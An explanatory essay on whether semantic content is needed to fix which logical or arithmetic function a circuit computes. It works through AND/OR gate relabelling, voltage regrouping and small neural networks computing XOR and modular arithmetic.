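# Is semantic content needed to fix which function a neural circuit computes?

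## What it means to ask which function a circuit computes

Neuroscientists describe cells in the visual cortex as computing a sum, and researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks describe part of a network as computing a logical function such as AND. Philosophers of computation ask what makes it true that a physical thing computes a particular mathematical function. Someone can know everything about how a device responds to its inputs and still not know which function it computes, because the same responses fit more than one function. This problem is called the indeterminacy of computation. Some philosophers conclude that which function a device computes depends partly on meaning, that is, on what its states are about. Others, notably Frances Egan, hold that it does not.

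Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate G with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. This is all one can learn about G with an ordinary laboratory voltmeter. Which logical function does G compute?

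The natural answer is AND, which is right if high voltage counts as true. If low voltage counts as true, G's output is true whenever at least one input is true, so G computes OR. For example, when the left input is low and the right input is high, the output is low. If high counts as true, these voltages represent false, true, false, which fits AND and not OR. If low counts as true, the same voltages represent true, false, true, which fits OR and not AND. The engineer Ralph Slutz had an essentially similar example in about 1950.

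### From a physical table to a function

A function here is a set of pairings that gives each input, or combination of inputs, one output. AND pairs (true, true) with true and the other three combinations with false. A truth table lists these pairings row by row, usually with 1 for true and 0 for false. Two functions are different if they give different outputs for even one input. AND and OR, for example, differ on two of the four rows.

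A physical table looks much the same but has no 1s or 0s. It lists which physical input states (voltages or water pressures, for example) produce which physical output state. Fresco and colleagues call such a list a grounding function and insist that nobody may make one up to suit a purpose. A proposed physical table is a scientific hypothesis about the device, subject to the usual constraints on such hypotheses.

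Getting from the physical table to a truth table takes two steps. The first is a grouping, which sorts many physical states into a few types. For example, wires at 0.31 and 0.58 volts are in different physical states, and treating both as "low" groups them. The second is a labelling, which assigns mathematical values to the types, either 1 to high and 0 to low or the other way round. A grouping together with a labelling is a reading of the physical table.

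The indeterminacy in G arises at the second step. The first step can also be indeterminate, as Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir show in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. If a device has three voltage ranges instead of two, they can be sorted into two types in more than one way.

### Trained circuits

An engineer who builds a logic gate usually decides in advance which voltage counts as 1. Much of the current interest in the problem concerns devices for which nobody made that decision.

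An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and each unit has a number called a bias. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, adds its bias, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. One common rule keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if two incoming activations are 0.9 and 0.2, their weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is −0.5, the total is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, so under this rule the unit's activation is 1.1. With a bias of −2, the total would be −0.4 and the activation would be zero.

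A training program normally sets a network's weights and biases, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The program starts from more or less random values, runs the network on examples, compares each output with the one the network should have given, and shifts each weight and bias slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. A trained circuit is a part of the resulting network, perhaps only a few units and their connections, that produces some behaviour of interest.

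For a circuit of this sort, the physical table can be as complete as G's. Anyone who has the weights can calculate every unit's activation for any input, which no neuroscientist can do for a piece of cortex. Although activations are already numbers, they still need labelling, as voltages do, because an activation of 1.1 could count as true, as false, or as a quantity in its own right. The network's designers chose what its inputs and final outputs encode, but typically not what the units in between encode.

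### Which computation, and whether there is one

Individuating a computation means settling what makes it the computation it is and when two systems perform the same one. A gate that runs on water pressure can have the same truth table as an electrical gate. The two then compute the same thing in an obvious sense, even though they use different physical quantities, and a theory of individuation has to explain what that sense is.

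Which function a system computes is a different question from whether it computes at all. A theory of computation should also answer the second question, by explaining what separates laptops, which compute, from stomachs, hurricanes and rocks, which most people think do not. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) distinguishes the two questions and points out that a philosopher can appeal to meaning in answering one but not the other. For example, Jerry Fodor's slogan was that there is no computation without representation, so a system whose states represent nothing is not a computer. Yet he also held that the type of computation a system performs depends on the syntax (the formal features) of its states, and not on what they represent. Shagrir himself thinks that meaning enters into both answers.

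Gate G raises only the question of individuation. Accepting that G computes something does not help us determine whether it computes AND or OR.

### Two kinds of content

The content of a state is what the state stands for or is about, and the argument over G depends on a distinction between two kinds of content. A high voltage on G's left input has mathematical content if it stands for 1, or for true. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* gives the example of a system that adds. The theorist maps the system's physical states, such as populations of neurons firing, to the numbers being added and their sum, and the states can then be said to represent those numbers.

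G could be connected to a robot's gripper, as in an example from Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. The input wires come from sensors on the grasping surface, and a high voltage on one of them means that there is pressure on the surface's left side. This specific content concerns something in the world. One kind of content can change without the other. If the same wires came from a pair of smoke detectors instead, a high voltage could still stand for 1, but it would no longer have anything to do with pressure.

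Anyone who says that G computes AND has already given its states mathematical content, because AND is a function of truth values and G's states are voltages. Egan accepts this. Asking whether "content" matters to computation therefore doesn't separate the two sides, since both can say yes. They disagree about whether specific content is needed to fix the mathematical content.

Shagrir takes cases like the gripper to show that specific content selects the labelling. Suppose that a high voltage at each input means pressure on that side, and that a high output means pressure on both sides at once. It then seems right to label high as 1 and say that G computes AND. But if low input voltages mean pressure, and a low output means pressure on at least one side, it seems right to label low as 1 and say that G computes OR. If he is right, Egan has a problem, because she regards specific content as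 a gloss, an informal characterization that theorists add for their own explanatory purposes. If a gloss selects the function, the function is partly a gloss too, and Egan wants computational structures to be as real as written texts or maps.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The positions in this debate are easier to compare with three claims set side by side, each of them plausible enough when taken alone.

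1. The circuit computes one definite function.
2. The physical facts inside the circuit leave several functions open.
3. Nothing outside the circuit, content included, helps to fix which function it computes.

If neither the facts inside a circuit nor the facts outside it settle which function it computes, then nothing does, and there is no one function that it computes. This assumes that a circuit cannot compute AND rather than OR as a brute fact, with nothing to make it so, an assumption that no party to the debate seems inclined to deny. So at least one of the claims must be false.

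Fresco and colleagues give up the first claim. On their view, there may be no fact of the matter as to whether G computes AND or OR. They do not regard this as a defect, and think a brain might even benefit from it by using one structure for several tasks. David Chalmers gives up the first claim in another way, by accepting that some systems perform more than one computation, which he does not see as a cause for alarm. Fresco and colleagues reject settling for the answer that G computes "either AND or OR". That answer still predicts what G will do, but it is less informative than either answer alone, and a scientist who settled for it would be stopping too early.

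Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst deny the second claim. They hold that the computation is the structure the physical table has before anyone assigns truth values to it, and that the inside of the circuit completely determines this structure. They can agree that AND and OR are different logical functions and that G's voltages do not determine which one to assign to G, but they deny that this choice is a computational one.

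That leaves the third claim, which two groups reject. In the first, Shagrir and Mark Sprevak say that the outside factor is content, and Michael Rescorla agrees only for some computations, chiefly those that figure in cognitive science. In the second, Gualtiero Piccinini says that the outside factor is the way the circuit interacts with its surroundings, which he describes without mentioning what any state is about. Given Piccinini's alternative, even if G proves that something outside the circuit fixes its function, we need a further argument to show that this factor is content.

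Egan is harder to place than any of them. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she maintains that specifying how the gate behaves under different input voltages fully determines its computational description, which seems to deny the second claim. But in the same reply she allows that external facts make a difference between Shagrir's two cases, and objects only that these facts are causal and do not concern what represents what, which sounds more like a denial of the third. Papayannopoulos and colleagues instead count her among the pragmatists, who hold that scientists' explanatory aims single out the relevant computation. Whether her account succeeds depends partly on which of these positions she holds.

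Writers use the word "indeterminacy" for different claims. Papayannopoulos and colleagues use it to mean that a system's physical dynamics alone do not pin down one computation. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, define it as the stronger condition in which there is no fact of the matter about which function the system is computing. A semantic theorist can accept that G is indeterminate in the first sense but deny that it is indeterminate in the second once G is at work in a gripper.

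### Why this is not the claim that everything computes everything

The puzzle about G is easy to confuse with an older and more notorious argument that computation depends on the observer. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves through a limited number of states according to fixed rules. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, maintains that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. If so, saying that a brain computes does not distinguish it from a wall.

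The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as would a device that alternates between two states.

The usual replies all criticize the mapping. Jack Copeland objects that whoever constructs it has chosen the computation first and then divided up the object to fit. The mapping also fails to support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, since a rock at temperature T in the evening may well not go on to T+1. And the sun causes the rock to reach T+1, not the rock's being at T.

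None of this applies to G. Its output depends causally on its inputs, and the physical table gives the output for every combination of inputs, including any that never occur. Both readings use the same voltages on the same wires at the same time, and neither groups physically dissimilar states together. Shagrir argues that gates of his own design meet the conditions Chalmers and others set for genuine implementation, yet implement more than one logical function.

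The range of readings is also narrow, unlike that of Searle's wall, which is supposed to run any program. Three of G's four input combinations give one output and the fourth gives the other. Exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is true, is true for two combinations and false for the other two. Relabelling an input only reorders the combinations, and relabelling the output only swaps which value appears three times. So with the voltages grouped as high and low, no labelling makes G compute exclusive or, even if each wire has its own convention.

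Still, both puzzles involve how computational states are assigned to physical ones. Searle makes two claims. The first is that any object computes anything, and he thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably block it. The second is that computational states are never intrinsic to the physics and always depend on someone's assigning them. He supports this partly with Ned Block's logic gates, in which engineers assign 1 to a certain voltage only by convention. Requiring real causal structure rules out the wall and the rock, but it doesn't remove the need for that convention. G meets the requirement, and its high voltage can still be a 1 or a 0.

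## Two ways the physical facts can leave the function open

A complete physical table can fit several functions for two reasons. We can keep the same groups of physical states and change their labels, which is how gate G turns from an AND gate into an OR gate. We can also sort the physical states into different groups. For each kind of change, we can work out exactly which functions it leaves open and which it rules out.

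### Swapping the labels

The simplest case is a gate with only two voltages. Block's example in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* uses 4 and 7 volts, and Mark Sprevak's uses 0 and 5 volts. Dewhurst (2016) sets out Sprevak's gate as a table in *Individuation Without Representation*. It behaves like gate G, with 5 volts as the high voltage and 0 volts as the low one. The first three columns below are its physical table, and the last two are its readings.

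| Left input | Right input | Output | If 5 V is 1 | If 0 V is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table of AND. The fifth swaps 0 and 1 throughout the fourth, in the outputs as well as the inputs. The top row, 0, 0 → 0, becomes 1, 1 → 1. The second row, 0, 1 → 0, becomes 1, 0 → 1. The third row, 1, 0 → 0, becomes 0, 1 → 1. The bottom row, 1, 1 → 1, becomes 0, 0 → 0. The result is the truth table of OR.

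The same procedure works for any function f of two inputs. Suppose that someone has swapped the labels and wants to know the output for inputs whose new labels are x and y. Their old labels were NOT x and NOT y, so the old label of the output was f(NOT x, NOT y), and its new label is the opposite of that. A uniform swap therefore turns f(x, y) into

NOT f(NOT x, NOT y).

Logicians call this function the dual of f. If f is AND, the dual is NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), which is true unless both inputs are false, so it is equivalent to x OR y. This equivalence is one of De Morgan's laws, and the paper *Computational Individuation* treats these laws as the mathematical form of the puzzle about AND and OR.

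The rule also pairs NAND, which is true unless both inputs are true, with NOR, which is true only if both are false. It pairs XOR (exclusive or), which is true when the inputs differ, with XNOR, which is true when they match. NOT is its own dual. An inverter's output is low when its input is high and high when its input is low, so it turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 whichever voltage is 1.

Sixteen functions take two truth values and give one, because each of the four rows of the truth table can have either output. Fresco and Miłkowski point out in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* that the swap changes twelve of them. The remaining four each copy or reverse one input and ignore the other.

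Fresco and colleagues show that larger circuits are more prone to the problem, if one counts all possible functions. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n truth values, and only the 2^(2^(n−1)) that are their own duals avoid it. These make up a quarter of the functions with two inputs, a sixteenth of those with three, and one in 65,536 of those with five. But the functions that engineers or brains use may not be typical of all possible functions, and Fresco and colleagues claim only to have shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who thinks the useful ones are exempt.

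Block describes a circuit that adds two binary digits with an XOR gate, which gives the ones digit of the answer, and an AND gate, which gives the digit to carry. For 1 + 1 the circuit gives 10, which is two in binary. Dewhurst notes that swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns the XOR gate into XNOR and the AND gate into OR. The relabelled circuit gives 01, 10, 10 and 11 for 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0 and 1 + 1, so it computes x + y + 1.

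A circuit that adds three binary digits, however, still adds after 0 and 1 are swapped. If k of its inputs were 1 before the swap, 3 − k are 1 afterwards. The swap also turns the output from binary k into binary 3 − k (00 becomes 11, and 01 becomes 10), so the output is still the correct sum.

Even in this case, the swap changes what the parts compute. The digit to carry is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. An engineer can produce it with three AND gates, one for each pair of inputs, that feed into an OR gate. After the swap, the circuit produces the same carry with three OR gates that feed into an AND gate.

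### A separate convention for each wire

So far each voltage has had the same label on every wire. If we instead choose the labels for the left input, the right input and the output separately, Sprevak's gate has eight labellings.

| 1 on left input | 1 on right input | 1 on output | Function | Rows with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | x AND y | 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 5 V | NOT x AND y | 1 |
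| 5 V | 0 V | 5 V | x AND NOT y | 1 |
| 0 V | 0 V | 5 V | x NOR y | 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 0 V | x NAND y | 3 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | x OR NOT y | 3 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | NOT x OR y | 3 |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | x OR y | 3 |

These are all eight functions with one or three 1s among their four outputs. Since relabelling can always be undone, it can turn any of the eight into any other.

The eight labellings of an XOR gate give only two functions, because swapping the labels on any one wire turns XOR into XNOR and swapping them on a second wire turns it back. The remaining six two-input functions also form pairs. "Always true" pairs with "always false", and for each input, the function that copies it pairs with the one that reverses it. An inverter therefore computes NOT only if both its wires share a convention, and if their conventions are opposite, it copies its input.

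The physical table does determine which of these families a gate belongs to. In Sprevak's gate, changing the left input changes the output only when the right input is at 5 volts. In an XOR gate, changing either input always changes the output. Anyone can check this with a voltmeter without deciding which voltage counts as 1.

So the physical table rules out far more functions than it leaves open. A gate with four inputs has five wires and therefore 32 labellings, so relabelling can give it at most 32 of the 65,536 four-input functions. Chip designers group functions in a similar way but also ignore the order of the inputs, and their scheme sorts the 65,536 functions into 222 families.

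### Sorting the voltages differently

All of these readings sort the voltages into the same two types. In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Shagrir describes a gate whose voltages can be sorted in more than one way. It responds differently to voltages in three ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (5 to 10 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so a table with six rows is enough to describe the gate.

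| Inputs, in either order | Output | Middle counts as low | Middle counts as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if the middle range counts as low, and OR if it counts as high. Low voltages are 0 and high voltages are 1 in both columns, so the difference does not come from swapping the labels.

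Under some groupings of voltages, the gate has no truth table. Suppose that low and high voltages form one type and middle voltages form another. Two low inputs give a low output, while a low input and a high input give a middle output. The inputs are of the same type in both cases, but the outputs are of different types. Papayannopoulos and colleagues list this grouping as theoretically available for their similar gate, but it would fail there too, because two low inputs give a low output and two high inputs give a middle one.

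Regrouping can change a gate's function in ways that swapping labels cannot. Swapping labels can turn AND into OR, because they are duals, but Shagrir's example includes a second gate where regrouping does more. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and in the middle range otherwise. The gate computes XOR if the middle range counts as low, and OR if it counts as high. XOR and OR belong to different families, so no relabelling could turn one into the other. Together, the two gates add two binary digits on one grouping and are just a pair of OR gates on the other.

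Sometimes regrouping preserves the function but changes which inputs and output the gate had on a particular occasion. In a later example from Shagrir, the output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and in the middle range otherwise. This gate computes AND whether the middle range is grouped with low, as 0, or with high, as 1. But when both inputs are in the middle range, the gate maps 0, 0 to 0 on the first grouping and 1, 1 to 1 on the second.

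Shagrir considers the objection that a gate with three ranges really computes one function of three values, and that AND and OR are simplified versions of it. Shagrir argues that it doesn't matter whether this deeper function exists. If two people each use a device to add, we count the devices as doing the same computation, even if only one of them responds to a third range of voltages. The comparison depends on the structure behind the task.

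He also offers a variant in which there may be no deeper function. The gates respond to only two voltage ranges, but their temperature varies in a way that fits a different function. This variant is less persuasive because the two readings concern different physical quantities, so one could say that the device has two physical tables and performs a computation with each. That reply is harder to make about the version with three voltage ranges, because both readings use the same voltages.

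### Numbers instead of truth values

The physical facts can also leave the function open when the inputs and outputs are numbers rather than truth values. Fresco and colleagues describe a box with two inputs and an output that vary continuously. On one labelling of the voltages, the output is always the sum of the inputs. If each number is replaced with 2 raised to that number, the output is always the product of the inputs, because 2^a × 2^b = 2^(a+b). For example, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8.

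The rule for duals is a special case of a more general one. Let r be any relabelling that gives different labels to different states, and let r⁻¹ convert the new labels back to the old ones. Then r turns f(x, y) into r(f(r⁻¹(x), r⁻¹(y))). With two truth values, the only r that changes anything is NOT, so each function has just one dual. With numbers, there are infinitely many relabellings. Adding 1 to every label, for example, turns x + y into x + y − 1.

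According to Fresco and colleagues, the fact that 1 volt and 2 volts go into the box and 3 volts come out does not show that the box simply adds, because accumulating voltages is not the same as adding numbers. The slide rule, which Papayannopoulos and colleagues use as an example of relabelling, supports this. Sliding one scale along the other adds two lengths, but the marks are spaced logarithmically, so the number at the end is a product.

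A neuron can be ambiguous in the same way. The lobula giant movement detector helps a locust escape objects about to hit it. According to Fresco and colleagues, one can describe the cell body as adding its inputs, or as multiplying two quantities by adding their logarithms. If anything settles whether the inputs are logarithms, it lies outside the part of the cell that combines them.

Regrouping also affects continuous devices. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output voltage is the product of its input voltages. Each input is between 0 and 0.2 volts, between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.8 and 0.9. Two inputs in the top range give at least 0.64 volts, and every other combination gives at most 0.45. If the voltages are grouped into those above and below 0.5 volts, the device can be described as an AND gate, or as an OR gate if the labels are swapped. It can also be described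 as a multiplier if the finer differences are kept, or as an adder if each voltage is labelled with its logarithm.

### Why a cure for one problem may not cure the other

Papayannopoulos and colleagues conclude that philosophers have conflated two kinds of indeterminacy. Regrouping indeterminacy, which the literature calls abstract or functional indeterminacy, concerns how voltages are grouped. Relabelling indeterminacy, which the literature calls interpretative indeterminacy, concerns how the groups are labelled. Fresco and colleagues cover both with a single definition, because what they call a labelling can group voltages as well as name them. They leave open whether the two kinds are really different. The gate that computes either XOR or OR is a good reason to think they are.

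A system can have either kind without the other. Gate G's two voltage ranges have a gap between them, which is an obvious physical reason to treat them as two types, but the gap doesn't help determine how to label them. Conversely, Papayannopoulos and colleagues suggest that under each of several groupings, a device could compute a function that is its own dual. Swapping the labels uniformly would then make no difference, but the choice of grouping would remain open.

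Shagrir's second gate leaves the function open in both ways. With two groupings and a uniform choice of labels for each, it can compute XOR, XNOR, OR or AND. A theory that selected the grouping but not the labels would leave two candidates, either XOR and XNOR or OR and AND. A theory that fixed only the labels, by always assigning 1 to the higher type, would leave XOR and OR.

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, propose a solution only for regrouping. They set relabelling aside partly because Gualtiero Piccinini regards it as something observers do that changes nothing about how a system works, and takes the real problem to be finding the right grouping. But they also note that the choice between AND and OR comes up again after someone has settled on a grouping. Their solution could therefore identify the right grouping and still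 not determine whether a gate computes AND or OR.

The two kinds also differ in what follows when nothing restricts the grouping or labelling. Unrestricted grouping leads to Putnam's and Searle's arguments that a rock or a wall can implement any program. Unrestricted labelling leads to the problem of deviant encodings, in which a trivial machine solves a hard problem because the labels already contain the answers. For example, a machine that only reports whether a string of symbols ends in 1 can "test" for prime numbers if somebody has labelled all the primes, and nothing else, with strings that end in 1. Requiring real causal structure excludes the wall but not this machine, which has real causal structure. Papayannopoulos and colleagues do not try to draw the line between acceptable and deviant labellings.

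### Is high voltage naturally 1?

Dewhurst sees no reason why 5 volts could not be 0 rather than 1. This challenges the easiest way to avoid relabelling, which is to say that the higher voltage simply is 1. It does seem natural to call Sprevak's gate an AND gate, an intuition Dewhurst traces to the convention of associating 0 with low values.

Block's gate goes against the convention. Two 4-volt inputs give it a 4-volt output, and every other combination gives 7 volts. Block calls it an AND gate, with 4 volts as 1, and adds that it is an OR gate if 4 volts is 0. Some of his other gates don't have a higher state at all. In one, a cat strains at its leash only when it sees two mice that have been let through to their cheese, and its straining opens the way for a third mouse to reach some cheese. Block labels a fed mouse 1 and a hungry mouse 0, but a fed mouse is not higher than a hungry one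 in any sense that would also apply to voltages.

It is more promising to identify a state by what it does in the gate than by how high its voltage is. Block writes that 1 in an AND gate is the state that appears as output when, and only when, both inputs are in that state. This picks out 4 volts in his gate and 5 volts in Sprevak's, and it would work for the mice too. Block himself treats calling this state 1 as a convention, but could someone use the state's role, rather than a convention, to decide which state is 1?

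But 0 has the same role in an OR gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Consider the mirror image of Sprevak's gate, whose output is 0 volts only when both inputs are at 0 volts. If the state with this role were always 1, both gates would compute AND, and no gate of either kind would compute OR. The labels would also clash if the output of Sprevak's gate fed into its mirror image, because 5 volts on the wire between them would be 1 as an output and 0 as an input.

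Engineers can avoid such clashes by stipulating that the higher voltage is 1 throughout a machine. This gives every two-state gate a definite function, but only by convention. If they had made the opposite stipulation, the same gates with the same voltages would have computed the dual functions.

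## The same problem in a small trained network

One or two units are enough to show that relabelling and regrouping are both possible in a neural network. The smallest examples use hand-chosen weights, so every number is easy to check. Training adds further complications.

### A single unit

A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, and turns on only if the total is at least zero. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) describes one with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, equivalent to a bias of −1.5. Each input adds 1 to the total when it is on and 0 when it is off.

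| Left input | Right input | Total | Unit | If on is 1 | If off is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | off | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| off | on | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | off | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| on | off | 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 | off | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| on | on | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | on | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Like gate G, the unit computes AND if on represents true and OR if off represents true. Bland says it computes AND, but only after stipulating that 0 represents false and 1 represents true. Without that stipulation, an activation of 1 has to be assigned a truth value, just as a voltage does.

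Training usually needs a smoother rule than a threshold, because it relies on calculating how a slight change in each weight would change the error. One such rule, the sigmoid, turns a total t into 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which lies between 0 and 1. With the same weights and bias, the unit's four outputs are 0.18, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.62. The unit computes AND if outputs above 0.5 count as 1, and OR if outputs above 0.25 do. This is regrouping rather than relabelling, because the higher outputs count as 1 in both cases.

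Bland deals with this by requiring the outputs to be close enough to 0 or 1. He describes a network of three units that computes XOR with threshold units. With sigmoid units, its output is 0.44 if exactly one input is on and 0.42 otherwise, so by his standard it computes no function. It would compute XOR if outputs above 0.43 counted as 1 and those below as 0. Multiplying all its weights by 100 brings the outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the choice of cutoff hardly matters.

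Training pushes a network's final outputs towards 0 and 1 if those are the targets, but units in the middle have no targets of their own.

### A network that computes XOR

No single threshold unit can compute XOR. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, gives a network that does it with two hidden units, which are units between the inputs and the output. They follow the rule, known as ReLU, that turns negative totals into zero. The output is

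y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 |

Even if 1 means true for the inputs and the output, the function that the first hidden unit computes depends on how we read its activations, which are 0, 1, 1 and 2. A cut at 0.5 turns them into 0, 1, 1, 1, so the unit computes OR. A cut at 1.5 turns them into 0, 0, 0, 1, so it computes AND. With no cut, it adds the inputs. If 0 and 2 form one group and 1 forms the other, the unit computes XOR on its own. Swapping which group counts as true gives NOR, NAND and XNOR.

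The rest of the network rules out the cut at 1.5. The output is 0 in the first row and 1 in the second, and the second hidden unit is at 0 in both, so the difference must come from the first hidden unit. A cut at 1.5 erases that difference by putting 0 and 1 in the same group.

But this depends on what else the unit feeds into. We could connect it to two threshold units, each with a weight of 1, and give one a bias of −0.5 and the other a bias of −1.5.

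| First hidden unit | Total with bias −0.5 | State | Total with bias −1.5 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | off | −1.5 | off |
| 1 | 0.5 | on | −0.5 | off |
| 2 | 1.5 | on | 0.5 | on |

The first of the new units turns on when at least one input is 1, and the second turns on only when both are. The two units divide the same activation at different points, at the same time. A third unit could use the sum itself. If later units are supposed to settle the reading, an account has to explain what happens when they support different readings.

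The weights in the textbook example were chosen by hand. According to the textbook, gradient descent, the usual training method, would rarely find such clean whole numbers. Less tidy weights make the problem worse. Suppose that training leaves the first hidden unit with weights of 1.3 and 1. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), its activations are then 0, 1, 1.3 and 2.3. If the second hidden unit's outgoing weight changes from −2 to −2.3, the network's outputs are 0, 1, 1.3 and 0, and a cut at 0.5 still makes this XOR. But the first hidden unit now has four different activations instead of three. A cut at 1.15 makes it a copy of x₁, which no grouping could do before. If any grouping is allowable, the unit can compute every two-input function except "always true" and "always false". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerate groupings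 of this sort in XOR networks that they trained.

Training can also arrive at a different network altogether. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR from random starting weights. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families, which solve the task using different functions. This is possible because XOR concerns only four combinations of inputs, while the network has an output for every pair of numbers. For example, the network

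y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

also gives 0, 1, 1, 0. But if both inputs are 0.5, its output is 0, while the textbook network's is 1. Its first hidden unit is active only for the inputs 1, 0, so no cut could make that unit compute OR. Someone who knows the weights can tell the two networks apart without choosing any labels, and can also see that each still has several readings.

### Addition or multiplication

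Relabelling turned sums into products in the box with continuously varying voltages, and it can do the same in a network that handles only a few symbols. Suppose a network's inputs and output are tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. Here the list is A, B, C and D, and the network combines them as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | B | C | D |
| **B** | B | C | D | A |
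| **C** | C | D | A | B |
| **D** | D | A | B | C |

If A, B, C and D stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, the network adds modulo 4: it adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 4. If they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 3, it multiplies modulo 5. Each number i in the first set of labels corresponds to the remainder of 2^i after division by 5 in the second. The powers are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 8 leaves a remainder of 3.

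According to the table, B and C give D. On the first reading, 1 + 2 = 3, and on the second, 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3. The table also has D and D giving C. On the first reading, 3 + 3 = 6, which leaves 2, and on the second, 3 × 3 = 9, which leaves 4. The other entries also fit both readings, because adding exponents multiplies the powers, as it did for the box. Since 2^4 = 16 leaves 1, the powers repeat after four steps, as the sums do.

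Would it help to look inside the network? One way to build it is to represent the tokens as rotations. A is no turn, B a quarter turn, C a half turn and D three quarters. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (−1, 0) for C and (0, −1) for D. To combine two rotations, it uses the standard formulas

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

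For B and C, the cosine is 0 × (−1) − 1 × 0 = 0 and the sine is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1. The result is (0, −1), which is D. The formulas for adding angles are also the formulas for multiplying two complex numbers, so the network's inner workings are no more evidence for addition than for multiplication.

Trained networks do something very similar. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. They found that it places the numbers on a circle and combines rotations. It uses five main rotation speeds at once, and only the correct answer gets the highest possible score from all five. Removing those five reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other speeds improved it slightly. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*,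 derived a formula for suitable weights in a simpler type of network and found that gradient descent produces the same features. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that the choice of training settings can lead to a qualitatively different mechanism.

Nanda and colleagues' network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1, whose position shows which number it is. The input for 100 is no larger than the input for 3. It represents 100 because the researchers gave that name to that position.

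The four-token example has a larger counterpart. If we replace each number i from 0 to 111 with the remainder when 3^i is divided by 113, the table for addition modulo 112 becomes the table for multiplication of the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. For example, 2 becomes 9, and 5 becomes 17 because 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17. The sum 2 + 5 = 7 then corresponds to 9 × 17 = 153, which leaves 40. The new label for 7 is also 40, because 3^7 = 2,187 leaves 40.

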